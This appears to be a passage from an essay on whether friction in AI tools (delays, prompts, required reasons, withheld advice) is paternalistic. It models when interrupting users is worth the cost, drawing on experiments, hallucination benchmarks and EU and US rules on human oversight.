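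Withheld advice is harder to classify. Dworkin thinks withholding information clearly interferes with a person who has a right to it. He is less sure that a father interferes with his daughter if he doubts her financial sense and leaves her share of the money to a sibling to manage, because she had no legal claim to it. A chatbot sold as a tutor that only asks questions resembles the father's case. The woman has a better claim to an answer if she pays for a chatbot that normally gives advice.

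Whether a user consents to a delay depends mostly on how she came to use the design. She consents if she switches on a setting that makes her wait, but not just by opening the chatbot. She can't consent to a disguised delay, because she doesn't know it is deliberate. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, a message about processing the image disguised a deliberate wait. A company that did this in a commercial product would be lying to its users for their own good.

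The third condition is about motive. A company that requires users to give a written reason so that it can defend itself in court is not being paternalistic, though users may have more reason to object than if it were.

| Design | Does it interfere? | Does she consent? | Is it only for her good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question she can dismiss | Barely | Only if she chose it | Probably |
| 30-second delay | Slightly, and more if disguised | Only if she chose it and knows it is deliberate | Probably |
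| Required written reason | Yes | Only if she chose it | Less clearly, since the record may protect the company |
| Withheld advice | Yes, if she has a claim to the advice | Yes, if she chose a chatbot that works this way | Probably |

### Libertarian and asymmetric paternalism

Whether a design is paternalistic and whether it is wrong are separate questions. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend libertarian paternalism, which steers people towards their own goals but leaves every option open. Its main tool is the nudge, which must be easy and cheap to avoid. Sunstein (2024) counts reminders and warnings as nudges, but not anything that imposes significant material costs. A question that users can dismiss is therefore a nudge. Requiring users to give a reason is not, and neither is withholding advice, because users can't avoid either. A 30-second delay is a small burden but also unavoidable,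 so it is at best a borderline case.

Thaler and Sunstein also argue that some influence is inevitable, because any way of presenting a choice affects what people choose. An AI tool has to display its advice somehow, and showing it instantly in a confident tone is a design decision too. This is a good reason to think the ordinary interface isn't neutral, but it doesn't justify every extra step. A company has to choose some layout, but it can easily avoid requiring users to give a written reason.

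Colin Camerer and four colleagues proposed a stricter test in 2003, which they called asymmetric paternalism. A rule passes if it greatly helps people who make errors and costs everyone else little or nothing. In a simplified version of their formula, the benefits exceed the costs when

$$pB > (1-p)C + I$$

where $p$ is the share of people who would make the error, $B$ is what each of them gains, $C$ is what each of the others loses, and $I$ is the cost of running the rule. If one user in ten would make the error, each of those users has to gain more than nine times what each of the others loses, even before counting $I$.

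One of their examples is a cooling-off period, which lets someone who buys from a door-to-door salesman cancel within a few days. A buyer who is sure of her choice loses almost nothing. She might buy from a salesman only once a year, but if she asks an AI for advice 50 times a day, a 30-second delay each time would add up to 25 minutes of waiting. Designs that interrupt only doubtful or dangerous cases fit the test much better.

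### Does the design make people think, or steer them?

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch published the best-known objection to nudges in 2010. In the passages quoted in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018), they argue that a nudge that influences someone by means other than rational persuasion can reduce her autonomy even if it leaves all her options open. Her choice reflects the designer's tactics as well as her own evaluation. They think such influence can be more insidious than open constraint. A driver whom the law forces to wear a seat belt, for example, at least knows why she is wearing it.

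Hausman and Welch's own work provides a good defence of reflection interventions. They exempt cooling-off periods and "mandated choice" because these counteract flaws in people's decisions without pushing them towards any particular option. A delay works like a short cooling-off period, and requiring users to answer before they see the advice is a kind of mandated choice. Hausman (2022) writes in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that paternalistic nudges rely on the same mental mechanisms that cause the flaws they aim to correct. A default pension plan, for instance, works because people tend to do nothing. A question that gets a user to reread a contract doesn't depend on such a weakness. In *Taking Paternalism Out of Nudge*, Abdukadirov, King and Wille (2016) similarly class timely reminders and helpful feedback as non-paternalistic, because the designer hasn't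 decided in advance which choice is best.

But a design only earns this exemption if it really works by making people think. When Bo and colleagues left the final answer out of an AI's advice about jars of sweets, many people apparently kept their own estimates because they didn't want to do the sum. That is steering through laziness, much like a default. The signal detection measures give a rough way to tell the difference: if $c$ moves but $d'$ doesn't rise, users have become more or less willing to accept advice in general and may not have thought any harder. (A change in $c$ can still be reasonable if the design truthfully informed them that the AI is worse than they believed.)

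The choice of when to show a prompt can also favour one option. If "Are you sure?" appears whenever a user accepts the AI's answer but never when she rejects it, accepting takes more effort than rejecting. Asking the question in both cases would fix this, but it would interrupt users more often.

### Boosts

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) propose "boosting" as an alternative to nudging. A nudge changes what people do, while a boost improves their ability to decide for themselves. For example, doctors and patients reason better about test results when the results come as counts ("10 out of 1,000 people") instead of probabilities. Presenting a result this way is a short-term boost, because it helps only with that problem. Teaching people to convert probabilities into counts themselves is a long-term boost, and in one experiment the skill had not declined after 15 weeks.

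Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff also suggest distinguishing nudges from boosts by what happens when the intervention stops. It was probably a nudge if people go back to their old behaviour, and more likely a boost if the improvement lasts. By this test, the prompt that made clinicians justify antibiotic prescriptions was mostly a nudge, since most of its benefit disappeared after it was switched off. The Behavioural Insights Team's reflective chatbot had no detectable effect on later decisions. Warnings and reminders can still be short-term boosts, which Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff say largely overlap with nudges that inform people.

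Forced thinking is also hard to describe as "empowering" in the sense of a boost, which Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff define as an offer that people may refuse and whose purpose they can see. Users can't refuse a requirement to write down their reasons, so it doesn't fit this definition even if it builds skill. A course on spotting AI errors, or a practice mode that users can turn on, fits the definition better.

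Recent writing on AI instead defends compulsory friction as protection for users' long-run independence. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) argues that fluent AI answers with a single conclusion lead people to stop judging for themselves. It proposes that groups of AI agents act as forcing functions instead of converging on one answer. *Against Frictionless AI* argues more broadly that removing effort also removes the "desirable difficulties" through which people grow. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, focus on autonomy within a specific area of skill, such as a radiologist's ability to govern her own work when reading scans.

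John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher of liberty, opposed letting people sell themselves into slavery, and Dworkin reads this as a similar argument for restricting someone's freedom now to preserve more of it later. But Mill's case was extreme. A person who lets an AI do her tax return may lose a skill she never wanted and gain some free time. The argument is stronger for skills that people want to keep or that others depend on. Even then, it needs evidence that friction preserves those skills, and the experiments so far have been too short to provide it.

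### Who decides what is high-stakes?

A company that interrupts users only for high-stakes decisions has to choose which decisions count. It may interrupt them on topics that could get it sued, but not on topics that keep people using the product. *The Power to Nudge* (Schmidt, 2017) examines a similar complaint about governments, that nudges are inconspicuous and so give officials power that citizens can't control. In *Nudge and Democracy*, Farrell (2011) writes that he and Cosma Shalizi object less to coercion than to the lack of feedback from the people being nudged.

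The best reply is that the company already has this power, because it decides how confident the AI sounds and which warnings to leave out. Removing every prompt would not take that power away. The company could publish its criteria, let outsiders audit them and record how often users override each prompt. Hausman and Welch suggested that citizens may find it easier to monitor openly coercive policies than nudges, according to socialscience.international's *Daniel Hausman*. Compulsory steps have a similar advantage, since users are more likely to notice and complain about a box they have to fill in than a subtle change of wording.

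Subtlety is a problem for accuracy prompts because researchers disguised the standard one as a pretest. The dog in *AI Watchdog* was conspicuous, yet its warnings reduced compliance without making people flag more manipulation. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that nudging can be compatible with good reasoning, but that this creates its own risk of manipulation because designers can rely on people to reason their way towards the designers' ends. For example, a company could ask thoughtful questions about a rival's product and none about its own.

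Hidden influence doesn't always violate autonomy. *The Heteronomy of Choice Architecture* (2015) argues that arranging people's choices doesn't necessarily put them under someone else's control. Under a narrower test that Dworkin discusses, a nudge limits a person's autonomy if, once she knew about its influence, she would reject it and the nudge would stop working. Most people who share news would probably not object if they learned that a question was there to remind them about accuracy. The biased questions about a rival's product would fail this test.

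### Insult and dislike

Competent users may take a prompt to stop and think as an insult. Gingerich (2015) reports that the philosopher Jeremy Waldron found "an element of insult" in Sunstein's case for nudges. A surgeon with 20 years' experience may feel insulted by an on-screen question about whether she has considered other diagnoses.

Requiring every user to stop and think is less insulting than singling some out, since it implies nothing about any one of them. Surgeons already have to complete safety checklists, whether they are experts or beginners. A prompt also need not assume that a surgeon is incompetent, because even a careful surgeon can be careless at the end of a night shift. But these points only answer the charge of paternalism if the prompt asks a question worth asking. A surgeon who gets the same pointless question 30 times a day has good reason to think the designers don't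 value her time.

The people a design is meant to protect can also resent it. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026) asked people with cognitive impairment and their caregivers about protective features in AI systems. Caregivers especially emphasised the benefits, while almost all the participants with mild impairment described tensions, including a loss of autonomy. One said, "This kind of care makes me suffocate." Some found the interventions themselves a mental burden, and some warnings didn't reduce uncertainty because users couldn't understand them.

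Users may dislike a design that improves their decisions, so their dislike is poor evidence that it doesn't work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which argues for preserving human oversight, concedes that users may prefer systems that let them rely on AI too much. In UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction*, Professor Gosline says people often fail to recognise when friction has improved their performance. People also judge influence by whether they like its goal. In experiments that Dworkin describes, respondents on both the left and the right tended to support a nudge when it came with an example that suited their politics, and to oppose the same nudge when the example didn't.

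Still, annoyance is itself a drawback, and someone may dislike a design because her priorities differ from the designer's. Dworkin distinguishes weak paternalism, which corrects the means people choose, from strong paternalism, which overrides their goals. If a user wants the right answer but is too impatient to check it, a delay serves her goal. If she would rather have a decent holiday plan in one minute than a perfect one in ten, forcing her to think replaces her goal with the designer's. Sunstein accepts in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that people who reject a nudge may well have good reasons.

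### When somebody else bears the harm

Mill held that preventing harm to others is the only good reason to use power over someone against her will. "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant," he wrote (quoted in Pomona College's *Paternalism*, 2012). A hospital that makes a doctor explain why she accepts an AI's diagnosis does so mainly for the patient. The requirement interferes with the doctor, perhaps without her consent, but it doesn't meet Dworkin's third condition, so it isn't paternalistic towards her.

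Making a doctor stop and think could still be paternalistic towards the patient if he had knowingly accepted the risk. Dworkin compares a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers to protect smokers who consent to the harm, with a ban on pollution, which protects people who don't. Patients are usually more like the people breathing polluted air, because they rarely know which software their doctor consulted or how carefully she checked its output. The same is true of a bank's customers when a programmer approves an AI's change to the payment system.

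Much stronger measures become acceptable when people harm others, and Sunstein writes that nudges "are not enough" in such cases. Doctors and lawyers have also accepted duties to patients and clients. A lawyer who signs a brief already vouches for its contents, so she can't reasonably object that checking her citations is a private matter. Her professional freedom exists largely to serve her client, so it entitles her to use her judgment but not to skip the work.

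But a prompt that makes users stop and think has to protect people in practice. A doctor who thinks harder and then rejects a correct diagnosis has harmed her patient, so a hospital can't justify the prompt by showing only that overreliance fell. Doctors also need to be able to overrule both the AI and the prompt, since patients rely on their judgment.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) applies similar reasoning to discrimination by AI. Its "selective friction" design always shows the decision-maker the model's prediction and adds a yellow flag when the model is uncertain. The paper presents this as a way to prompt reflection while preserving the decision-maker's autonomy. The benefit to the people affected depends on whether the uncertainty estimates are accurate and whether the decision-maker has learned what the flag means.

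Relying on AI often puts both the user and other people at risk. Most of the court filings in Charlotin's database came from people representing themselves, who mainly damage their own cases when they cite a fake precedent. But they also waste the court's time and may force the other side to pay a lawyer to look for a case that doesn't exist. Those harms to others seem to justify requiring a citation check, but not an essay on whether to sue at all.

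### Is the benefit fairly shared?

Forced thinking may be most helpful to people who already like to think. In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing functions helped people with a high need for cognition more on average, although high and low scorers gained almost equally on one of the two measures. In the psychiatric experiment that *AI Watchdog* cites, forcing functions failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

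A benefit can be fair even if some people get more from it than others. A library is worth more to people who enjoy reading, and that isn't a reason to close it. But compulsory friction takes up everyone's time, including that of people who don't benefit. If some users do benefit more than others, that is a good reason to make friction optional for personal decisions.

For professional decisions, fairness to patients matters more than fairness to doctors. Patients don't choose a doctor by how much the doctor enjoys thinking hard, and they shouldn't be less safe with one who doesn't enjoy it. A hospital could add protections that don't depend on this trait, such as an automatic check for dangerous drug combinations.

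### Consent, opt-outs and disclosure

The most direct way to avoid paternalism is to get users' consent in advance. A programmer who knows she gets careless late at night could set her coding agent to require a written reason for any deletion after 10 p.m. But at eleven she may want to turn the setting off. If she can do so instantly, it hardly restrains her, and if she can't, it holds her to a decision she now rejects. A sensible compromise would be to let her cancel the setting, with the change taking effect the next morning.

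Consent means less when people have little choice. An employee may accept her employer's software only because she needs the job. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) argues that apparent consent doesn't prove autonomy, since someone who has gradually handed her judgment to an AI may be entirely satisfied. This weakens simple appeals to consent on both sides of the debate, including the claim that users' satisfaction with instant answers shows they chose to give up checking.

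An opt-out preserves freedom, but the people who most need to stop and think may be the ones who opt out. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers who used AI to generate ideas, one participant copied the AI's output word for word when it was easy to use, then rejected the version with added friction. The researchers conclude that people who trust AI too much are the least likely to accept friction, but they did not vary the order of the conditions, so the evidence is only suggestive. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* raises the opposite worry about AI that steers people's choices, which is that people will stop wanting to override a system that is so convenient and so often right. Since people can opt out too readily or not at all, designers would have to record how many do so and what happens to their decisions afterwards.

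A user should probably be able to opt out of the stop-and-think step for decisions about her own life, even if she will sometimes regret it. When a patient could be harmed, the hospital should decide whether to turn the step off, and it should have to justify that decision to someone other than the doctor who finds the step annoying.

Adjusting the friction to each user is meant to spare people who don't need help. In work on AI "choice engines", Sunstein (2024) points out that home energy reports seem to make some unwilling recipients worse off, and that sending them only to people who want and would benefit from them could do much more good. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes a writing tool that unlocks more of the AI's abilities as the user engages with the task. But software has to monitor users to rate their competence, and being singled out for extra questions is more insulting than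 following a rule that applies to everyone. Adjusting the friction to the case rather than the user, as the yellow flag does, avoids both problems.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and it may reduce effectiveness only slightly. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default choice worked just as well when people were told that it had been set because defaults usually influence decisions. An interface could explain a delay just as openly: "Your answer is ready. We'll show it in 30 seconds so that you can form your own view first." Buçinca and colleagues tested only a disguised delay, so it is unclear whether users would spend an openly explained one thinking or looking at their phones.

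## When is an interruption worth its cost?

An interruption is worthwhile when the harm it prevents outweighs the time it takes plus the harm it does by making people reject good advice. If an AI is right 98% of the time, interrupting every user is probably worthwhile only if following wrong advice does many times more harm than rejecting right advice. Interrupting users only in doubtful cases is much easier to justify, but the signals that could identify those cases tend to miss the errors an AI makes with confidence.

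### A simple model

The calculation needs five quantities:

- $e$ is the AI's error rate, the share of its advice that is wrong.
- $G$ is the gain from interrupting when the advice is wrong, measured as the rise in the share of correct decisions.
- $L$ is the loss from interrupting when the advice is right, measured as the fall in that share.
- $H$ is the harm of following wrong advice divided by the harm of rejecting right advice.
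- $c$ is the cost of the user's time (not the signal detection measure with the same letter). Its unit is the harm of rejecting one piece of right advice.

Interrupting everyone is worthwhile if

$$e \times G \times H > (1 - e) \times L + c$$

The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues provides example values. Forced thinking raised the share of correct ingredients from 8% to 27% when the AI was wrong, so $G$ is 0.19. The earlier back-calculation from their overall scores puts $L$ at about 0.05. If both mistakes are equally harmful and time costs nothing, the error rate has to exceed

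$$\frac{L}{G + L} = \frac{0.05}{0.24} \approx 21\%$$

The simulated AI in that experiment was wrong 25% of the time, just above this threshold, which is consistent with the gain of about one percentage point in overall accuracy. With an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, the interruption is worthwhile only if $H$ is above (0.98 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.19), or about 13.

The time an interruption takes makes the test harder to pass. If rejecting a right answer adds 50 minutes to a professional's work, a 30-second delay is a hundredth of that, so $c$ is 0.01.

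| AI's error rate | $H$ must exceed, if time is free | $H$ must exceed, if $c$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| 2% | 13 | 16 |
| 1% | 26 | 31 |
| 0.1% | 263 | 316 |

If rejecting a right answer wastes only five minutes, the same 30-second delay makes $c$ equal to 0.1, and at a 2% error rate $H$ has to exceed 39. Delays are therefore hardest to justify for small decisions, even if they seem short.

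These numbers illustrate the method and shouldn't be used to guide decisions at a hospital or law firm. They come from one task, and the loss, $L$, is especially uncertain and could be zero or 0.10. If $L$ were zero, an interruption that took no time would be worthwhile at any error rate. If $L$ were 0.10, the threshold for equal harms would rise from 21% to 34%.

An organisation could estimate its own values, but the rate of rare errors is hard to estimate precisely. If reviewers check 300 of an AI's answers and find 6 wrong, they would estimate the error rate at 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. Even if $G$ and $L$ were known exactly, the harm ratio needed could be anywhere from about 6 to more than 35. To estimate $G$ and $L$, the organisation would have to show the prompt to a random half of its users and find out later which advice was right.

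### The worse mistake depends on the advice

The same AI tool can have very different harm ratios for different answers. If a program that examines photographs of moles wrongly calls one harmless and the doctor agrees, the patient has an untreated cancer. If the program is right but the doctor disagrees, the patient has an unnecessary biopsy. If the missed cancer is 100 times as bad as the unnecessary biopsy, $H$ is 100. With the example values, an interruption is then worthwhile once more than about 0.3% of the "harmless" verdicts are wrong.

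When the program labels a mole suspicious, the harms are reversed. Following a wrong verdict leads to an unnecessary biopsy, and rejecting a right one leaves a cancer untreated. $H$ is now 1/100, so the interruption is worthwhile only if more than 96% of the "suspicious" verdicts are wrong. The program should therefore prompt the doctor to look again when its verdict is benign, but not when it is suspicious. Showing "Are you sure?" on every verdict would lead some doctors to skip biopsies that their patients need.

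### What changes as AI gets better

A falling error rate weakens the case for interrupting everyone. When an AI improves from 10% wrong to 2% wrong, the harm ratio needed to justify this rises from 2.4 to 13. The remaining errors are also likely to be harder to spot, which lowers $G$. If $G$ halves, the ratio needed rises to about 26. A user who rejects a better AI's advice also gives up a better answer, which may raise $L$.

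But better AI may also raise $H$, because people give it more serious work and drop other safeguards. Suppose a clinic uses an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, but only for minor complaints, where the harm ratio $H$ is 2. Interrupting isn't worthwhile, because $H$ would have to be at least 2.4. A few years later the error rate is 1%, and the clinic lets the AI clear chest scans without a second reader. $H$ now has to be at least 26, but if a missed tumour is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary second look, $H$ is 200 and interrupting is easily worthwhile.

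The model holds $G$ fixed, which makes the interruption look better than it should in the second case. A doctor who sees the prompt on every scan will find nothing wrong 99 times in 100, and people respond less to prompts that are usually pointless. If that reduced $G$ from 0.19 to 0.02, the ratio needed would be nearly 250, and the interruption would no longer be worthwhile. So rare, severe errors mostly justify interrupting people only occasionally.

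### How often current models guess

The error rate also depends on which AI people use, because some models guess when they don't know an answer and others decline. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI comparison company Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions in fields such as health, law and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, not how often it is wrong overall. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

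The differences are large. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

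The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so we can use it to estimate how often a model is wrong when it does answer. The table leaves out partial answers. Its last column uses the values of $G$ and $L$ from the meal experiment and ignores the time an interruption takes.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given | $H$ must exceed about |
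|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4% | 6% | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 13% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 21% | 1 |

Fable 5.2 knows far more of the answers than Argon but also gives about six times as many wrong ones. Which of the two is the better adviser depends on the harm that a wrong answer does. Going by these percentages, Fable is better unless a wrong answer does about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. Argon spares its users most of the errors, but leaves them to find about half of the answers themselves. (Withholding some advice may also keep experts willing to accept the rest, as Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment suggested.)

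These error rates are higher than users would see in everyday use, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy for the models. The rates also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The effort setting matters too, since Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. A company that has worked out when to interrupt users of one model would need to work it out again for the next.

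### Interrupting only some cases

Selective triggering means interrupting users only when some signal suggests that a case needs it. Let $D$ be the share of wrong answers that the signal flags, and $A$ the share of right answers that it flags by mistake. If time is free, interrupting the flagged cases is worthwhile when

$$H > \frac{(1 - e)\,L}{e\,G} \times \frac{A}{D}$$

The first fraction is the harm ratio needed to justify interrupting everyone. If a signal flags 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, interrupting users only when an answer is flagged divides the required ratio by 12. At a 2% error rate, it falls from 13 to just over 1.

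In 10,000 pieces of advice, 200 would be wrong. With the example values, the two policies compare as follows:

| | Interrupt everyone | Interrupt flagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | 10,000 | 610 |
| Time lost, at 30 seconds each | 83 hours | 5 hours |
| Wrong advice: extra correct decisions | 38 | 23 |
| Right advice: correct decisions lost | 490 | 25 |

Interrupting everyone still prevents more of the errors that come from wrong advice. The 9,390 unflagged cases contain 80 wrong answers, and interrupting those cases too would prevent about 15 more bad decisions but lose about 466 good ones. That is worthwhile only if $H$ is above 31, which it might be for a deletion that nobody can undo.

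The comparison assumes that people treat unflagged advice as they did before, but they may take the lack of a flag as a sign that the answer is safe. If that made them follow an extra 29% of the 80 unflagged errors, they would make as many new mistakes on wrong advice as the flags had prevented. They would also follow more of the right advice, so the flags could still help overall, but mostly where wrong advice isn't especially harmful.

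### What could trigger an interruption

**Stakes.** Software can interrupt users when the topic or action looks serious, such as a drug dose or a payment. This selects cases with a high $H$, whether or not the AI is likely to be wrong. Its great advantage is that it works even when the AI is confidently wrong, because the trigger doesn't depend on the AI's confidence. It fails when the software can't detect the stakes. For example, someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet formula may not mention that the spreadsheet calculates doses for a children's ward. It also saves little time compared with interrupting every decision in a hospital or a court, where nearly all decisions are serious.

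Software can interrupt users when the AI's confidence in its answer is low. One of the ordinary designs in the meal experiment used a mild version of this by showing the AI's confidence only when it was low. This didn't do significantly better than the same advice without the confidence message, but the message required no action from users and may have been easy to ignore.

An uncertainty trigger also needs good calibration, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that expressions of uncertainty are often poorly calibrated. Most benchmarks reward a lucky guess more than an honest refusal to answer, which gives developers a reason to train models that sound sure. If an AI makes half of its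 errors with high confidence, the trigger will miss at least that half, and users probably find those errors the most convincing.

**Disagreement among models.** A program can put the same question to several models and interrupt when their answers differ. The traffic-light trial with Pakistani doctors used a similar method, in which three models rated each recommendation. Suppose two models are each wrong on 5 questions in 100 and give the same wrong answer on 2 of them. They disagree on 6 questions, and the user's model is wrong on 3 of those. Half the warnings are therefore right, which is very good compared with most alerts. But they miss two of the five errors the user's model makes, and the user may trust those answers more because a second model agreed. Models that learn from much the same text probably share many of their mistakes, so adding a third or fourth may not help much.

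**The user's behaviour.** Software could also detect signs that a user isn't checking. Liu, Zhou and colleagues had 77 people, recruited from two universities, use a chatbot for three tasks: ranking items by how useful they would be for survival, summarising an article and planning a trip. The researchers planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and used a browser extension to record clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses of three seconds or more. They then grouped similar sequences of actions.

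People who let few of the errors into their final work tended to read the task carefully first and to edit text after pasting it. Those who let in many often skipped the task description, copied whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot's answers. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, then accepted the error anyway. A trigger that counted hesitation as careful checking would miss these people, as it would have missed the lawyer in *Mata* who asked ChatGPT whether its case was real.

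A user's behaviour can reveal carelessness even when the AI is confidently wrong, so it usefully complements the AI's own uncertainty. But Liu and colleagues found only correlations and did not test an interruption. They present the work as a first step towards detecting overreliance as it happens. They also scored people by the planted errors that ended up in their work. Someone who pastes quickly will use right answers quickly too, so the patterns may identify people who accept all advice rather than people who can't tell good advice from bad. The time limit made it hard to finish without the chatbot, which may have encouraged copying. Outside an experiment, an expert might paste an answer at once because she can see that it is right.

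Stakes and uncertainty work better together. If the software can estimate the probability $p$ that a particular answer is wrong, it should interrupt when

$$p > \frac{L + c}{G H + L}$$

With the example values, and ignoring the time a check takes, the threshold is 21% when $H$ is 1, 2.6% when $H$ is 10, and 0.3% when $H$ is 100. So if an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the interface could show it directly to someone choosing a film but would ask someone choosing a drug dose to check it first.

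This rule can still miss a confident error, because the software's estimate of $p$ is too low for those answers. No model can reliably distinguish a 0.2% chance of error from a 0.4% chance on a single question, so for the most dangerous actions it seems safer to ignore the estimate and always ask the user. That is practical only if such actions are rare, as deleting a company's database should be.

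### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of possible automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a system could interrupt users for some decisions and not others.

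Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law requires suppliers to make awareness of automation bias possible, not to reduce the bias. That is a weak requirement, given how little a general warning achieved in the experiment with pictures of cells. A supplier could arguably satisfy it with a notice that has almost no effect on $G$.

The duty to make awareness possible applies only to suppliers, which may be the wrong organisations to hold responsible. Laux and Ruschemeier note that people's motivation and the way their employer organises the work contribute to automation bias, and the supplier controls neither. The employer only has to assign oversight to people with the right skills. Regulators would also find the rule hard to enforce. To prove that a benefits officer relied too much on an AI, they would need to know the right decision, and often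 nobody does.

The article includes one rule that is much closer to forced thinking. When an AI system identifies someone from biometric data such as a face, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. The stakes trigger this check, which is sensible because a false match could do far more harm than a delay. But the rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum uses where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and in those settings a false match can deprive someone of their freedom.

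None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the law, in areas such as education and criminal justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have EU safety rules.

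Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law, so the standards will probably determine what Article 14 means in practice. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias, and there is still time for that. A useful standard would make suppliers test for underreliance as well as overreliance, though Article 14 mentions only overreliance.

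### American guidance and company policy

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts more weight on whether clinicians can check the software's advice. Under a 2016 law, some decision support software doesn't count as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so they don't have to rely mainly on it. The FDA's 2026 guidance on clinical decision support explains how the agency applies this test. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption.

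This approach fits the evidence better than a duty to be aware of bias, because people catch more errors when checking is easy. In the model, a clear explanation raises $G$ but not necessarily $L$. But the test is only whether a clinician can review the reasons, and a busy doctor may accept a well-explained recommendation without reading the explanation.

In August 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT shouldn't directly answer some personal questions, such as whether to leave a partner. It should instead help the user think the decision through by asking questions and weighing the pros and cons. This is another trigger based on stakes, but here ChatGPT withholds its answer. When a good answer exists, the user loses far more from this than from a pause.

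The meal experiment gives a rough idea of how much more, because some participants had no AI. On the questions where the AI was wrong, 49% of these participants chose the right ingredient, compared with 8% of people with an ordinary design, so the gain from withholding the advice is 0.41. On the questions where the AI was right, their overall score implies that about 40% chose correctly, compared with 72%, so the loss is 0.32. If the harms are equal, withholding advice is worthwhile only when the AI is wrong more than about 44% of the time, roughly twice the threshold for forced thinking. At a 2% error rate, $H$ would have to exceed 38.

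Such a policy would therefore be a poor choice for questions about drug interactions or tax deadlines. It is easier to defend for a question about a relationship, where the chatbot has heard only one side and the best choice depends on what the user wants from life. No benchmark can measure the error rate of such advice, so we can't use the model to decide whether ChatGPT should give it.
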